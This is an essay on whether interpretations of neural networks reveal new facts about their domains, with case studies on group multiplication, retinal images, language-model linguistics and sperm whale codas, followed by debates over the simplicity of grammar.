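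The assumptions researchers build into a model can be much weaker than what they get out. Lemos and colleagues built two of Newton's laws of motion into their network model of the solar system, but not the inverse-square law that symbolic regression then found. Once they had assumed that forces act between pairs of bodies and add up, the observed accelerations largely determined how the force depends on mass and distance. McCormick counts symbolic regression among the successes because it works when researchers combine flexible models with explicit restrictions. Oh and Jin are right that the network might calculate the force in a way unlike nature's, but that hardly matters to a physicist who wants the law of gravitation.

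### Two explanations of the same network

Researchers can also arrive at different explanations of the same network, which makes it even harder to say what the network reveals about its domain.

One good example is a task for which mathematicians know all the correct answers. There are 120 ways to rearrange five cards in a row, and doing one rearrangement after another always has the same effect as some single rearrangement. A network receives two rearrangements and must name the one that has the same effect as doing both in turn. Mathematicians call a collection with this kind of operation a *group*, and the task is called group multiplication.

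*Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (2023) explains such a network in terms of *cosets*, the equal-sized sets into which a smaller group divides a larger one. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) gives the example of the whole numbers, which divide into even and odd. The 120 rearrangements likewise divide into five sets of 24, according to where they send the first card. According to the coset explanation, each unit of the network responds in nearly the same way to all the rearrangements in one set.

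For example, this could help a unit detect whether the first card ends up in position 4. The unit would take the number of the position where the first rearrangement puts that card, then subtract the number of the position whose card the second rearrangement moves to position 4. If the first rearrangement puts the card in position 2, and the second moves the card in position 2 to position 4, the result is 2 − 2 = 0. A nonzero result means that the card ends up elsewhere. With enough units for different cards and positions, the network can work out the whole combined rearrangement.

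Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) had proposed a different explanation, in which the network represents each rearrangement as a matrix and multiplies the matrices. This method also always gives the right answer, so correct outputs don't distinguish the two explanations. Some evidence from inside the network may not distinguish them either. A rearrangement can be written as a matrix with one row per card, where each row has a 1 in the column for the position where that card lands and zeros elsewhere. The first row then shows where the first card goes, which is exactly what the five sets record, so activations that track this information fit both explanations.

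*Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) shows that the pattern the coset study described in the units is enough for perfect accuracy if several further conditions hold. It points out that the coset study did not explicitly investigate how far they held. The coset study advises researchers to treat a proposed mechanism as a theory until they have thoroughly tested it, because more than one theory can fit the same observations. Its domain was unusually easy, because five cards have only 14,400 pairs of rearrangements and a researcher can check them all.

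*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) raises the question of whether such explanations are identifiable, meaning whether only one fits the evidence about a network. Even a tiny network can have two explanations that fit. Suppose a network receives two digits, each 0 or 1, adds them in a single unit, and outputs 1 if the total is exactly 1. We could describe it as detecting whether exactly one digit is 1, or whether the number of ones is odd. Both descriptions are correct for all four possible inputs. They differ only for three or more digits, which this network cannot receive. Someone who hoped to learn a general rule from it would have to look at longer strings in the domain itself.

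### Explanations as hypotheses

Explanations can still be useful to scientists. Sullivan argues that opaque models can show how a phenomenon might work, much as Schelling used coins to show how a city might become segregated. According to Oh and Jin, the philosopher Carlos Zednik makes a similar case for using explanations to explore a subject. An explanation used this way provides a hypothesis, and the evidence for it has to come from elsewhere.

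Oh and Jin accept this use on one condition. A faithful explanation cannot by itself show whether it has found a real feature of the domain or an accident of the training data, so even a hypothesis deserves attention only if it fits existing theory, agrees with evidence from better-understood systems, or can be tested. This condition is easy to meet, because nearly any explanation precise enough to be wrong can be tested.

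In chemistry, for example, a network's prediction that a compound kills bacteria can be explained by part of the molecule. Wong and colleagues (2024), in *Discovery of a structural class of antibiotics with explainable deep learning*, used explanations of this kind to find a new class of antibiotics. Chemists can test such an explanation by obtaining other compounds that contain the same part and trying them on bacteria. If those compounds work, the regularity holds no matter how the network arrived at its predictions. The test doesn't show how the compounds kill the bacteria.

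### Men's and women's retinas

Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial intelligence, explainability, and the scientific method*, followed a hypothesis-driven procedure from start to finish. Eye doctors cannot tell from a photograph of a retina whether it belongs to a man or a woman, but neural networks can to some extent. The team trained a network on photographs of healthy eyes and tested it on held-out photographs from two sources. The chance that it gave a randomly chosen male eye a higher "male" score than a randomly chosen female eye was 0.66 for one source and 0.73 for the other, where guessing gives 0.5. A network trained on shuffled labels did no better than guessing.

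The researchers then made attribution maps, which highlighted the regions that most influenced the output, mainly the blood vessels and the optic disc, where the optic nerve leaves the eye. They also used a second program to alter photographs to raise the network's score for "male" or "female". The photographs altered to look more "male" to the network had extra thick tubes resembling blood vessels and a sharper, more prominent disc.

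Delavari and colleagues used these pictures only as a source of hypotheses about eyes. They listed 14 measurable differences that the pictures suggested, such as "the optic disc is larger in males". They tested all 14 on 100 photographs not used in training, then tested those that held up on another 400, correcting for the number of tests.

| What the hypotheses were about | Proposed | Held in the first 100 | Held in the next 400 |
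|---|---|---|---|
| Size, brightness and edge of the optic disc | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Darkness of the ring around the disc | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Share of the retina, or part of it, covered by vessels | 6 | 3 | 1 |
| Size of the vessel-free area at the centre | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Number of vessel branches and junctions, and total length | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Five of the nine hypotheses held up in the second set of photographs. Three of those five concern closely related measurements, since vessels with more branches will usually have more junctions and a greater total length. The optic disc was prominent in both kinds of picture, yet all three hypotheses about the disc itself failed. Without the second set, the team would also have reported the four differences it could not confirm.

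Oh and Jin's objection does not affect the surviving results, because the researchers measured the differences in eyes without using the network that had suggested them. This also means the results don't show that the network relied on those differences, since an unfaithful explanation can still lead to a true hypothesis.

The team also taught the differences to 26 ophthalmologists. Before the lesson, the ophthalmologists picked the male eye from a pair 51.6% of the time, no better than chance. After about 15 minutes of instruction and practice, they did significantly better. The grandmasters who studied AlphaZero's moves also improved, but the ophthalmologists' teachers could say in words what to look for.

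All 500 test photographs came from one hospital in Vancouver, whose records did not include ethnicity, so the differences may not hold in other populations. They were also partly expected, because Yamashita and colleagues had already compared men's and women's retinas on about 40 measurements chosen from clinical knowledge and found differences in the vessels, the disc and the area around it. Delavari and colleagues object that this earlier study did not correct for the number of tests. With 40 tests at the usual 5% threshold, about two would come out positive by chance. Still, Yamashita and colleagues had identified much the same parts of the eye without using a network's explanations.

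### What a scientist needs from an explanation

These arguments and cases suggest a set of standards for anyone who presents an explanation of a network as a discovery about its domain:

- The explanation should be faithful whenever the claim relies on what the network does. Researchers can check this by intervening, as DeGrave and colleagues did when they swapped the markers on X-rays. A hypothesis that they confirm directly in the domain, like the one about retinal vessels, can do without it.
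- It should use the domain's own terms. Gambhir and colleagues note that physicists can inspect the visual patterns an image network has learned and still be unable to relate them to anything physical.
- It should be brief, counting its exceptions. If the explanation is as long as the data, it hasn't found a regularity that people can use.
- It should predict something new, preferably in a case where rival explanations disagree. A testcross does this for theories of inheritance. In mathematics a proof can take the place of a prediction, as it did for the knot theorem.
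- It should survive a change of network and a change of data. The formulas that Vafa and colleagues extracted changed from one sample to the next, and the X-ray networks did much worse at new hospitals.
- It should do better than simple baselines, including a network with random weights. Posner and colleagues cite a finding that large models of single cells do not yet beat simpler methods at predicting what happens when biologists alter a gene.
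- It should come with a list of the rivals that remain. McCormick proposes attaching a "mechanism card" to every claim about a mechanism. The card states what the researchers assumed about the mechanism and about their measurements, which questions those assumptions settle, and at least one observation that would prove the explanation wrong. If several explanations still fit, the researchers should report all of them, together with any conclusions on which they agree.

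## What language models have shown linguists that was new

Neural networks influenced linguistics long before today's language models. In the early 1990s, the linguist Alan Prince and the cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky developed *Optimality Theory*, which became one of the main theories of how languages organise their sounds. *On the proper role of linguistically-oriented deep net analysis in linguistic theorizing* (Baroni, 2021) calls Optimality Theory the most fruitful outcome of early attempts to combine linguistics with neural networks.

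The theory describes a grammar as a ranking of constraints, any of which a word may violate. For example, German speakers end "Rad" (wheel) with a "t" sound, although the plural "Räder" has a "d". One constraint forbids sounds like "b", "d" and "g" at the end of a word. Another requires a word to keep the consonants it has in speakers' memory. Pronouncing "Rad" with a "d" violates the first constraint, and pronouncing it with a "t" violates the second. The first ranks higher in German, so "Rad" ends with a "t" sound, while the second ranks higher in English, so "bad" keeps its "d".

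The principle came from networks in which each connection acts as a weighted constraint for or against certain units being active together. The network settles into the state that best satisfies the constraints overall, so two violations of weight 2 outweigh one violation of weight 3. Prince and Smolensky replaced the weights with a strict ranking, in which no number of violations of lower-ranked constraints can outweigh one violation of a higher-ranked constraint. Linguists can write down and test the resulting grammars without a network.

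The inventors of Optimality Theory borrowed a general idea about how networks compute, but linguists worked out the constraints by studying languages. Nobody extracted the theory from a trained network. Baroni wonders whether newer networks could inspire a similar theory, perhaps one based on storing and retrieving information instead of trees. So far, studies of these networks have produced narrower findings about particular constructions.

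### Degrees of subjecthood

Languages differ in what they treat as a subject. English uses "she" both in "she sleeps" and in "she sees him". In Basque, the word for the one who sleeps has the same ending as the word for the one who is seen, while the word for the one who sees has a different ending. Linguists call languages like Basque *ergative*.

In *Deep Subjecthood*, Papadimitriou, Futrell and colleagues (2021) looked for this difference in multilingual BERT. They trained probes to distinguish subjects from objects in sentences that contain both, then applied the probes to sentences with only one noun, like "she sleeps". The results reflected how the probe's training language treats such nouns. The scores also varied with whether the noun referred to something living, what case it had and whether the sentence was passive. In *What can language models tell us about language?*, a lecture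 to the generative linguists' association GLOW, Futrell (2026) describes passive subjects as less "subject-y" for the models than active ones, and presents this as a proof of concept for grammatical categories that come in degrees.

As Papadimitriou and colleagues point out, much of functional linguistics, which explains grammar partly through meaning and use, already treated subjecthood as a matter of degree. The model shows that a system trained only on text can end up with something similar.

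But a probe that outputs probabilities will give graded scores even for a category with sharp boundaries. If most subjects in its training sentences are people who do things, it will assign a lower probability to "the window" being the subject of "The window was broken". Graded scores therefore don't establish that the model itself uses degrees of subjecthood when it predicts words, and they aren't evidence about speakers.

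### A prediction about nested sentences

A study of subject-verb agreement led to an experiment with people. The study began with an LSTM, an older kind of network that reads one word at a time and carries information forward in memory cells. According to Baroni, who took part in the research, Lakretz and colleagues examined the network cell by cell and found two mechanisms for agreement. A few cells stored the number of one subject until its verb arrived. When these cells were not available, a larger group supplied a number, but it relied on nearby words.

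The two mechanisms lead to a surprising prediction about this sentence:

"The kid that the dogs near the toy like is tired."

The specialised cells store the singular number of "kid" and cannot also store the plural number of "dogs". At the first verb, the network therefore has to rely on the nearby noun "toy", so it should wrongly prefer "likes". At the second verb, it can use the stored number of "kid" and correctly choose "is". This prediction is surprising because "dogs" is closer to its verb than "kid" is to its own.

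In *Mechanisms for Handling Nested Dependencies in Neural-Network Language Models and Humans*, Lakretz, Hupkes and colleagues (2020) confirmed that the network had exceptional difficulty with the inner verb. It did fairly well when the inner subject was right next to its verb. People also found the inner agreement harder than the outer one, though Baroni reports that the difference was smaller than in the network.

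Linguists had known since about 1960 that people struggle with sentences nested inside other sentences, and had usually blamed limited working memory. The prediction about which verb would cause more trouble was more specific, and it came from an account of how the network works. Futrell and Mahowald cite it as a correct new prediction about people. The account therefore meets one of the most demanding standards for an explanation of a network, because it led to a new prediction about the domain that was confirmed when tested on people.

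The experiment is weaker evidence that people use the same mechanism. People might make more errors on the inner verb because they also store only one number, or because the interruption distracts them. The finding concerns how people process difficult sentences and does not add a rule to the grammar. Such sentences, with multiple nested dependencies, were practically absent from speech in a survey that Lakretz and colleagues cite. The project took about four years, and by the time it ended many engineers considered the LSTM obsolete.

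### Learning a rare construction from common ones

English speakers can say "a beautiful five days", even though "a" normally goes with a singular noun. Without "beautiful", "a five days" sounds wrong. Linguists had already described this construction, but it is so rare that one may wonder how anybody learns it.

Misra and Mahowald, in *Language Models Learn Rare Phenomena from Less Rare Phenomena* (2024), trained language models on modest amounts of text, with and without examples of the construction in "a beautiful five days". Models that had never seen a genuine example still learned it to some extent. After training models on text that also lacked related constructions, such as "a few days", the researchers concluded that the models had generalised from these more common patterns. They call the method *controlled rearing* because researchers decide what language a learner encounters,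 which nobody could ethically do with a child.

The study explains how a learner could acquire a construction without hearing it, but it trained only language models, and children may rely on other clues. Boguraev and colleagues later proposed something similar for sentences with gaps, where rare constructions seemed to reuse mechanisms from common ones. The two results suggest a general tendency in language models, which researchers could also look for in people.

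### A hypothesis about children and new verbs

English has two ways to describe giving: "She gave the ball to me" and "She gave me the ball". Psychologists have taught children invented verbs in only one of these patterns, as in "She blicked the ball to me", to find out when children will also use the other, "She blicked me the ball".

Misra and Kim used language models to search for conditions that might make it more likely. In *A systematic framework for generating novel experimental hypotheses from language models* (2024), they varied the sentences in which models met a new verb, then tested whether the models extended the verb to the other pattern. From the results they derived two hypotheses about children:

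- A child is more likely to extend the verb if the first sentences follow the usual preferences for ordering the two things after the verb. Speakers tend, for example, to put a pronoun before a longer description.
- The first of the two things after the verb matters more than the second. In "She blicked me the ball", a change to "me" should therefore affect learning more than a change to "the ball".

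Linguists already knew the ordering preferences. The new idea is that these preferences affect whether a learner extends a verb, mostly through the first position. Misra and Kim propose an experiment similar to the earlier ones with children, but leave the details to future work with specialists in language acquisition. Until someone runs the experiment, the hypotheses describe only how models learn.

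### A network trained on sperm whale clicks

In each of these studies, linguists knew which construction they wanted to investigate. Nobody has a grammar of sperm whale communication, or knows whether it has one. The whales exchange short series of clicks called *codas*, each lasting less than two seconds. Marine biologists had classified codas by the number of clicks and the timing between them. Different groups of whales use different coda types, so the types help identify a group, but nobody knows whether an individual coda means anything.

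Beguš, Leban and Gero (2023), in *Approaching an unknown communication system by latent space exploration and causal inference*, trained a network to imitate codas. They used 2,209 recordings of the five most common types, which all have four or five clicks. Their system has three parts, which learn together:

- The *generator* turns 100 numbers into a sound. Ninety-five of these numbers are random noise, and the other five, called *bits*, form a code.
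- The *discriminator* compares the generator's sounds with real codas and tries to tell them apart. The generator improves by making sounds that it cannot distinguish from real ones.
- A third network receives only the generated sound and tries to recover the code. Training rewards the generator when this succeeds.

The generator therefore has to make convincing codas in which each code audibly affects the sound. Because each code has only five bits, the researchers expected the generator to use them for properties that help make a coda sound real. Networks of this kind trained on human speech had learned to associate codes with words and parts of words, which gave the researchers some reason to trust the method on whales, where they could not check the answer.

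The next step was to find out what each bit controlled. During training the bits stayed between −1 and 1, and in this range each of them affected several properties at once. Earlier work with speech had suggested that one effect comes to dominate at extreme values. The researchers therefore proceeded as follows:

1. Choose the 95 noise values at random and set the bits to zero.
2. Change one bit in steps from −1 to 12.5, and generate a sound at each step.
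3. Measure a property of each sound, such as the number of clicks.
4. Repeat this with 2,500 sets of noise values and average the results.
5. Do the same for the other bits and other properties.

If Y(t) is the measured property when the bit has the value t, and s is a starting value, the effect is

effect(t) = average Y(t) − average Y(s)

The comparison is fair because every step uses the same 2,500 sets of noise values. The table gives the average change when a bit rises by one unit, for values above the training range. The last column covers variation in frequency between the clicks of a single coda.

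| Bit | Number of clicks | Average frequency | Variation in frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.082 | 128.58 | −10.42 |
| 1 | 0.079 | 10.99 | −10.42 |
| 2 | −0.087 | 4.56 | −30.74 |
| 3 | −0.038 | −8.71 | 21.09 |
| 4 | −0.083 | −15.18 | −21.83 |

Bit 0 has by far the largest effect on average frequency. Only bit 1 raises the number of clicks, and it also makes them more regular and closer together. Only bit 3 increases the variation in frequency.

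The evidence is clearest for bit 0. Bits 2 and 4 lower the variation by more than bit 3 raises it, so the case for bit 3 depends on the direction of its effect, not the size. Extreme values also make the sounds noisier, which may account for some of the changes. The researchers trained a second network with six bits and again found one bit that stood out for the number of clicks, but they do not report repeating the frequency results with it.

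Biologists already considered the number and timing of clicks important, so their appearance in the code made the rest more credible. The network also generated codas with more than five clicks, though it had never encountered any. The clicks in these codas were more regular and closer together, as they are in real codas of that length. Some of this may just follow from fitting more clicks into a short recording.

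Nobody had proposed that whales might encode information in the average frequency of a coda or in its variation between clicks. But the researchers had to choose each property themselves and write a program to measure it, which they list as a limitation. Bits 2 and 4 matched none of the properties they measured.

### From frequencies to "vowels"

The clue about frequency led people to examine the recordings directly. In November 2025, Beguš, Sprouse and colleagues published *Vowel- and Diphthong-Like Spectral Patterns in Sperm Whale Codas*, an analysis of codas from whales that had carried recording tags. They removed the pauses between clicks and looked at how strong each frequency was.

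Most codas fell into one of two groups. Below 10,000 hertz, the clicks in the first group had one strong frequency band, at about 5,780 hertz, and those in the second had two, at about 3,757 and 6,579 hertz. Phoneticians call such bands *formants* and use them to describe human vowels. When we speak, the vocal folds produce pulses of air, and the shape of the mouth and throat strengthens some frequencies. The first two formants are close together in "ah" and far apart in "ee". By analogy, the researchers called the first group *a-codas* and the second *i-codas*. They suggest that a whale's phonic lips produce the clicks, as our vocal folds produce pulses, and that an air sac beside them strengthens some frequencies, as our mouth does.

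They also found codas whose formants rose or fell from click to click, and compared these to diphthongs, gliding vowels like the one in "boy". The two discoveries correspond to the two properties that the network's code had pointed to. Beguš said in a November 2025 press statement, quoted in Gizmodo's *Sperm whales speak with their own unique alphabet*, that such networks help researchers look in a particular direction, but people still have to analyse the details.

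Ordinary acoustic analysis might have led to the same finding. Earlier researchers had noticed that some clicks have more than one strong frequency, but they had studied the clicks whales use to find their way and attributed the changes in frequency mainly to depth. The network's results suggested that frequency was worth examining in codas too.

Beguš, Sprouse and colleagues argue that the whales probably control the difference. The two kinds of click rarely occur in the same coda, whereas a random cause would often mix them. This rules out causes that change from click to click, but not a whale's depth or posture, which hardly changes in two seconds. Whales sometimes switch between one coda and the next, which is better evidence against these slower causes.

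Of 1,375 codas, the team excluded 108 because they could not identify the whale, and another 53 from three whales that had contributed few codas and no i-codas. Excluding whales partly because they lack one of the two patterns makes that pattern look more universal than it may be, though there may be a good reason to leave out whales with little data.

In April 2026, Beguš, Dąbkowski and colleagues reported in a larger study, *The phonology of sperm whale coda vowels*, that the two kinds of coda also behave like vowels in several ways. They analysed 3,948 codas from 15 whales, according to ScienceAlert's *Scientists Found Human Speech-Like Patterns in Sperm Whale Clicks*. The a-codas are generally longer than the i-codas, which divide into short and long ones. When a click at the edge of a coda does not match the rest, it often matches the neighbouring coda, much as people begin shaping their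 mouths for the next sound before finishing the current one.

The study also found that the frequency patterns depend partly on the traditional coda types. Codas with two separate clicks followed by three quick ones were about half a-codas and half i-codas, while a-codas were more common in other types, as National Geographic reports in *We're one step closer to understanding the sperm whale 'alphabet'*. A whale can produce either pattern with more than one rhythm, but this dependence qualifies the earlier claim that pattern and rhythm combine freely.

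### Objections to the whale vowels

Marine biologists have sharply criticised the vowel study. They think the patterns are more likely to be recording artefacts or by-products of alertness than language-like signals, according to the Science News article *AI eavesdropped on whale chatter. It may have helped find something new*. A network trained to imitate recordings will learn an artefact as readily as a vowel, because reproducing either makes its sounds more convincing. The X-ray networks that learned to recognise hospital markers had the same problem.

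Beguš and his colleagues reply that if the patterns were just by-products of making clicks, they would not be distributed so unevenly over the coda types. But alertness could change both the rhythm of a whale's clicks and the shape of its air sac, which would also produce an uneven distribution. The argument would be stronger if the difference remained when the likely causes were held fixed, or if whales responded to the difference when played altered codas.

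Sperm whales in the eastern Caribbean shortened the intervals between their clicks when ships were nearby (Bassi, *Sperm Whales Seem to Change Their Calls When Ships Are Near*, 2026). Researchers also detected more a-codas and had more trouble telling them apart from i-codas (National Geographic, *When ships are nearby, sperm whales change their calls*, 2026). The whales may be adapting their calls to the noise, or the noise may be hiding one of the two formants of an i-coda, making it look like an a-coda.

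The comparison with conversation is also uncertain. *Calibrating exchange-level claims about sperm whale codas against surrogates* (Cordivari, 2026), a preprint, tests the timing of codas in an earlier public dataset. In 13.6% of neighbouring pairs, a second whale began within two seconds after the first had finished. If each whale had kept its own timing regardless of the others, the figure would have been about 23.4%. The whales also overlapped much more often than chance predicts. They seem to react to each other, but they don't take turns as people do. The result assumes that the whales were within about 750 metres of each other on average, and it does not bear on whether the a- and i-codas exist.

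Beguš, Sprouse and colleagues say that their terms are analogies. Human vowels distinguish the meanings of words, and nobody has shown that coda vowels distinguish anything. They say the patterns may have another function or result from a mechanism that nobody yet understands. In a University of California announcement by Aubrey Spowart, Beguš says the study suggests a complexity approaching that of human language, but the evidence supports the paper's more cautious account.

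Other researchers have begun to use the vowel-like patterns in their own work. *Dual-Channel Contrastive Encoding of Sperm Whale Coda* (2026) trains a model with separate parts for a coda's rhythm and its frequencies, partly because of these patterns. Of the cases in this section, the codas are the closest to an example of people finding a regularity because a network drew attention to it. The pattern in the recordings is fairly well described, but its cause and its role in communication remain open questions.

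### Asking a model to analyse a language

A researcher can also ask a chatbot for a grammatical analysis. Futrell reports that Beguš and colleagues (2025) found that large models can draw accurate syntactic trees for some difficult sentences. This skill is useful, but testing it answers a different question from probes and interventions. A chatbot may repeat what it has read in linguistics books, and its explanation may not describe how it produces ordinary sentences. Futrell and Mahowald also reject such questions as a test of whether a model has learned grammar in their reply to critics, *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!* (2026). Many people would also fail the test one group of critics used, which asked models whether "Glarts glarts glart glarts glarts" is grammatical if "glart" can mean both an alien creature and the act of pleasing.

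### Baroni's complaint

This research had little effect on theoretical linguistics at first. In May 2021, Baroni looked up the 514 works that Google Scholar listed as citing an influential 2016 paper on agreement in neural networks. Only six were in theoretical linguistics, even by a generous definition, and three of those were opinion pieces. He also examined 37 recent theoretical linguistics papers from the archive LingBuzz, and none cited deep learning research.

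Baroni partly blamed the researchers who study networks. They usually checked whether a network had learned something linguists already knew, such as agreement, instead of using it to predict something new. They also changed models whenever engineers did, which made it hard for linguists to treat any particular network as a serious theory. At a 2018 workshop, 12 of 13 relevant papers studied LSTMs. Two years later, all nine studied transformers, and none gave a linguistic reason for the change.

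The choice matters because different networks draw different conclusions from the same data. Baroni describes an experiment by Kharitonov and Chaabouni that trained networks on just four examples:

aabaa → b, bbabb → a, aaaaa → a, bbbbb → b

In a string of five letters, the middle letter is also the third, so a rule that outputs the middle letter and a rule that outputs the third give the same result. For the longer string "aaabaaa", the middle-letter rule gives "b" and the third-letter rule gives "a". Transformers and one kind of LSTM showed a strong bias towards the middle letter, while another kind of LSTM and a convolutional network showed a strong bias towards the third. Baroni therefore proposed treating each network design as a theory of which grammars a learner will favour, and a trained network as a grammar that makes predictions about new sentences.

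By 2026, linguists were paying much more attention to this research, and Baroni's complaint that theorists ignore it no longer holds in its original form. Futrell and Mahowald's article in *Behavioral and Brain Sciences* drew 25 commentaries, many of them from linguists, and Futrell lectured on the subject to GLOW. An issue of the *Italian Journal of Linguistics* also discussed language models and syntactic theory, judging by *A conclusive remark on linguistic theorizing and language modeling* (2025) and the companion papers it cites.

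His deeper complaint, that the research has not changed linguistic theory, is still a serious one. Much of the new debate is about whether language models are relevant to linguistics at all, and only occasionally about a rule found in one. In their reply, Futrell and Mahowald say that models have not matched or surpassed linguistic theory in describing human language. They add that none of their own work on models would have been possible without concepts from linguistics, such as case marking, gaps and the two patterns for giving. Two of the most committed defenders of language models therefore regard them mainly as a new place to study ideas that linguists already had.

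### Possible and actual explanations

A model can show that linguists were wrong about what is possible even if it provides no new rule. Suzuki and Sugawara (2026) develop this argument in *Large Language Models as Modal Models in Linguistics* by distinguishing two kinds of explanation. A *how-possibly explanation* describes a way something could happen, while a *how-actually explanation* identifies the mechanism that makes it happen.

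Schelling's coins gave a how-possibly explanation of segregation. They weakened the belief that cities become segregated only if people have strong prejudices, even though coins are nothing like people. Similarly, some linguists hold that children could not learn certain rules from what they hear unless they were born with knowledge specific to language. A learner that lacks this knowledge but learns the rules would be a counterexample, whether or not it works like a child.

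Misra and Mahowald's models show that a learner can acquire the construction in "a beautiful five days" without encountering an example of it, and multilingual BERT shows that grammatical subjects need not form a category with sharp boundaries. Neither result establishes what happens in people.

According to Suzuki and Sugawara, a model that gives a how-actually explanation would have to take the same kind of input as people, broadly predict their behaviour, and have internal workings that correspond to the brain's at some suitable level of description. They argue that current language models do not meet these requirements. Lakretz and colleagues took a step in this direction by testing a network's mechanism against people's errors, but they did not compare the network with the brain.

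A model can be a counterexample to a claim only if it meets the claim's conditions, so a model trained on most of the internet does not refute a claim about what children can learn from the little they hear. *Large Language Models as Proxies for Theories of Human Linguistic Cognition* (Ziv, Lan and colleagues, 2026) converts the training data of eight models into years of human experience, assuming that a child hears 30,000 words a day. The smallest model was trained on about ten months' worth, GPT-2 on about 730 years' worth, and Meta's LLaMA-3.2-3b on more than 800,000 years' worth.

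Limits on gaps are a main point of dispute. English speakers accept "I know what the man bought at the antique shop" but not "I know what the man bought and the painting at the antique shop". In his lecture, Futrell cites research with Wilcox and Levy in which models learned several of these limits, sometimes from no more text than a child might hear, but failed to learn others. Lan, Chemla and Katzir reported further failures, in sentences with two gaps that depend on the same word. Futrell replies that the evidence for failure is not clear, and that even a real failure would not cancel what the models learned about simpler sentences.

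Ziv and colleagues also argue that a language model's success matters only as a sign that some other, more realistic learner without inborn grammatical knowledge would also succeed, since nobody in this debate thinks children are transformers. Those who make this inference have not said what that learner is, so it is hard to judge whether a model's success makes the learner's success any more likely. Ziv and colleagues accept that models could help in principle, but describe their present help as "quite limited".

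## Whether language has a simple structure to find

Linguists have so far found few new rules by studying language models. They may have searched the models badly, the models may handle language differently from people, or few simple rules may be left to find. Linguists and computer scientists disagreed about the simplicity of language long before they had such models to search.

### The case for a few deep principles

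Generative linguists, who work in the tradition Chomsky founded, expect all human languages to rest on a small number of innate principles, known as *Universal Grammar*. *Large language models are not about natural language* (2025), a commentary by Johan Bolhuis and colleagues, describes language as a computational system inside the mind that builds hierarchical structures of thought and develops with very little outside input.

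Such principles would narrow the choice of grammars, so generative linguists use them to explain how children learn a language from so little evidence and why languages are alike. A successful theory would permit every language that people could learn and no others.

Some judgments also seem to need a general principle to explain them. English speakers accept "How many cars did they ask if the mechanics fixed?" but not "How many mechanics did they ask if fixed the cars?" Both questions are unusual, so speakers are unlikely to have memorised the difference. According to Futrell and Mahowald, Everaert and colleagues argued in 2015 that statistical methods could not distinguish such sentences unless researchers built formal structures into the methods.

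If people can learn only grammars that follow the principles of Universal Grammar, they should fail to learn languages that break them. Futrell and Mahowald find little experimental evidence of such failure. In a 1993 study, a man with an exceptional gift for languages tried to learn artificial languages with three supposedly impossible rules. He apparently learned to mark negation and tense by word order, and he learned an unnatural kind of agreement, but he could not learn a rule that placed a marker by counting words. In a 2003 study, German speakers learned a supposedly impossible version of Italian about as quickly and accurately as the real language. These studies give Universal Grammar little support, but they do not refute it, because adults may treat such rules as puzzles and solve them without the abilities that children use for language.

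### The case for large statistical models

The computer scientist Peter Norvig, alone and with Alon Halevy and Fernando Pereira, has defended the opposite expectation, that an adequate account of language may have to be a large statistical model. The best reason to think so is that speakers know so many particular facts. For example, English speakers say "heavy rain" but "strong wind", and no short rule predicts which adjective goes with which noun.

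The AI researcher Richard Sutton goes further and calls the contents of minds "irredeemably complex". His argument is that, throughout the history of AI, general methods that learn from data have repeatedly overtaken methods that rely on researchers' knowledge of a subject. This is a good reason not to build a grammar into a language model, but a weaker reason to think that what the model learns has no short description. For example, the network that learned modular addition came to use Fourier analysis without anyone building it in, and researchers could write down the method it learned.

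A statistical model also need not be complex. In their reply to Bolhuis and other critics, Futrell and Mahowald point out that a grammar can be both probabilistic and hierarchical. Chomsky's rewriting rules become probabilistic if each one has a probability. Suppose that a noun phrase contains a prepositional phrase with probability 0.3, and that every prepositional phrase contains another noun phrase. The probability of exactly k prepositional phrases, each inside the last, is then

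0.3ᵏ × 0.7

A phrase built like "the key" has a probability of 0.7, one like "the key to the cabinet" has 0.21, and one like "the key to the cabinet in the hall" has 0.063. This grammar allows unlimited nesting and is still very short. We therefore can't tell from the success of probabilistic models whether language is simple. That depends on how many rules and numbers a good model needs.

### A large store of patterns

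Construction grammarians take a view between these two. They hold that speakers know many *constructions*, which are patterns that pair a form with a meaning, and that many of these patterns are only partly regular. "A beautiful five days" is an example. Futrell and Mahowald mention "green tea", whose meaning we can't work out from "green" and "tea" alone, although both words contribute to it.

If construction grammarians are right, nobody will reduce English to a handful of principles. English could still be simple in the sense of having a short description, because even a list of many thousands of constructions would be far shorter than the sentences they account for. The constructions may also share parts. The experiments on filler-gap sentences fit this view fairly well, since the models reused a mechanism across constructions but also processed "who" and "what" somewhat differently.

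Linguists used to doubt that anyone could learn a language from patterns of use without starting from abstract categories. In 1979, Steven Pinker argued that a learner who only compared the positions of words would make mistakes. From sentences like "People must fish", "People eat fish" and "People eat rabbits", the learner might conclude that "fish" and "rabbits" are interchangeable, and produce "People must rabbits". Ben Ambridge, who studies how children learn language, recalls this argument in a commentary on Futrell and Mahowald's article. He considers language models proof that a system can learn grammar without starting from such categories. The experiments on agreement suggest that the models still partly end up with something equivalent to rules and categories.

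The cognitive scientist Steven Piantadosi argues that language models refute Chomsky's approach and should replace it as the theory of language. Supporters point out that linguistic theory contributed little to the only machines that can use language well. Futrell and Mahowald reply that this replacement would discard hard-won discoveries and leave no way to ask why languages are as they are.

### Grammar as a real pattern

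Futrell and Mahowald defend a middle position. They think language models have learned much of the structure that linguists describe, and that this structure is real even if nothing in a brain or a network matches it exactly. They take the second idea from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who counts a pattern as real if it gives a compressed description that supports prediction.

Dennett imagines aliens who can predict human behaviour perfectly from the physics of atoms. They can calculate that a clump of atoms will move towards a coffee shop, but they don't know that the person wants coffee. Each prediction takes an enormous calculation, and the aliens miss what all coffee drinkers have in common. Beliefs and desires are real patterns because they let us make such predictions easily.

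Subject-verb agreement meets the same standard. The rule is short, and it predicts both the verb form in new sentences and the change from "are" to "is" when "key" replaces "keys". Inside a language model, thousands of weights may produce this behaviour through processes that correspond only roughly to "subject" and "plural". Someone who described all those weights without mentioning subjects would be in the aliens' position. The generative linguist David Adger holds a similar view. He compares the objects in his theories to quarks, which physicists accept because they give the best explanation, without knowing exactly what quarks correspond to.

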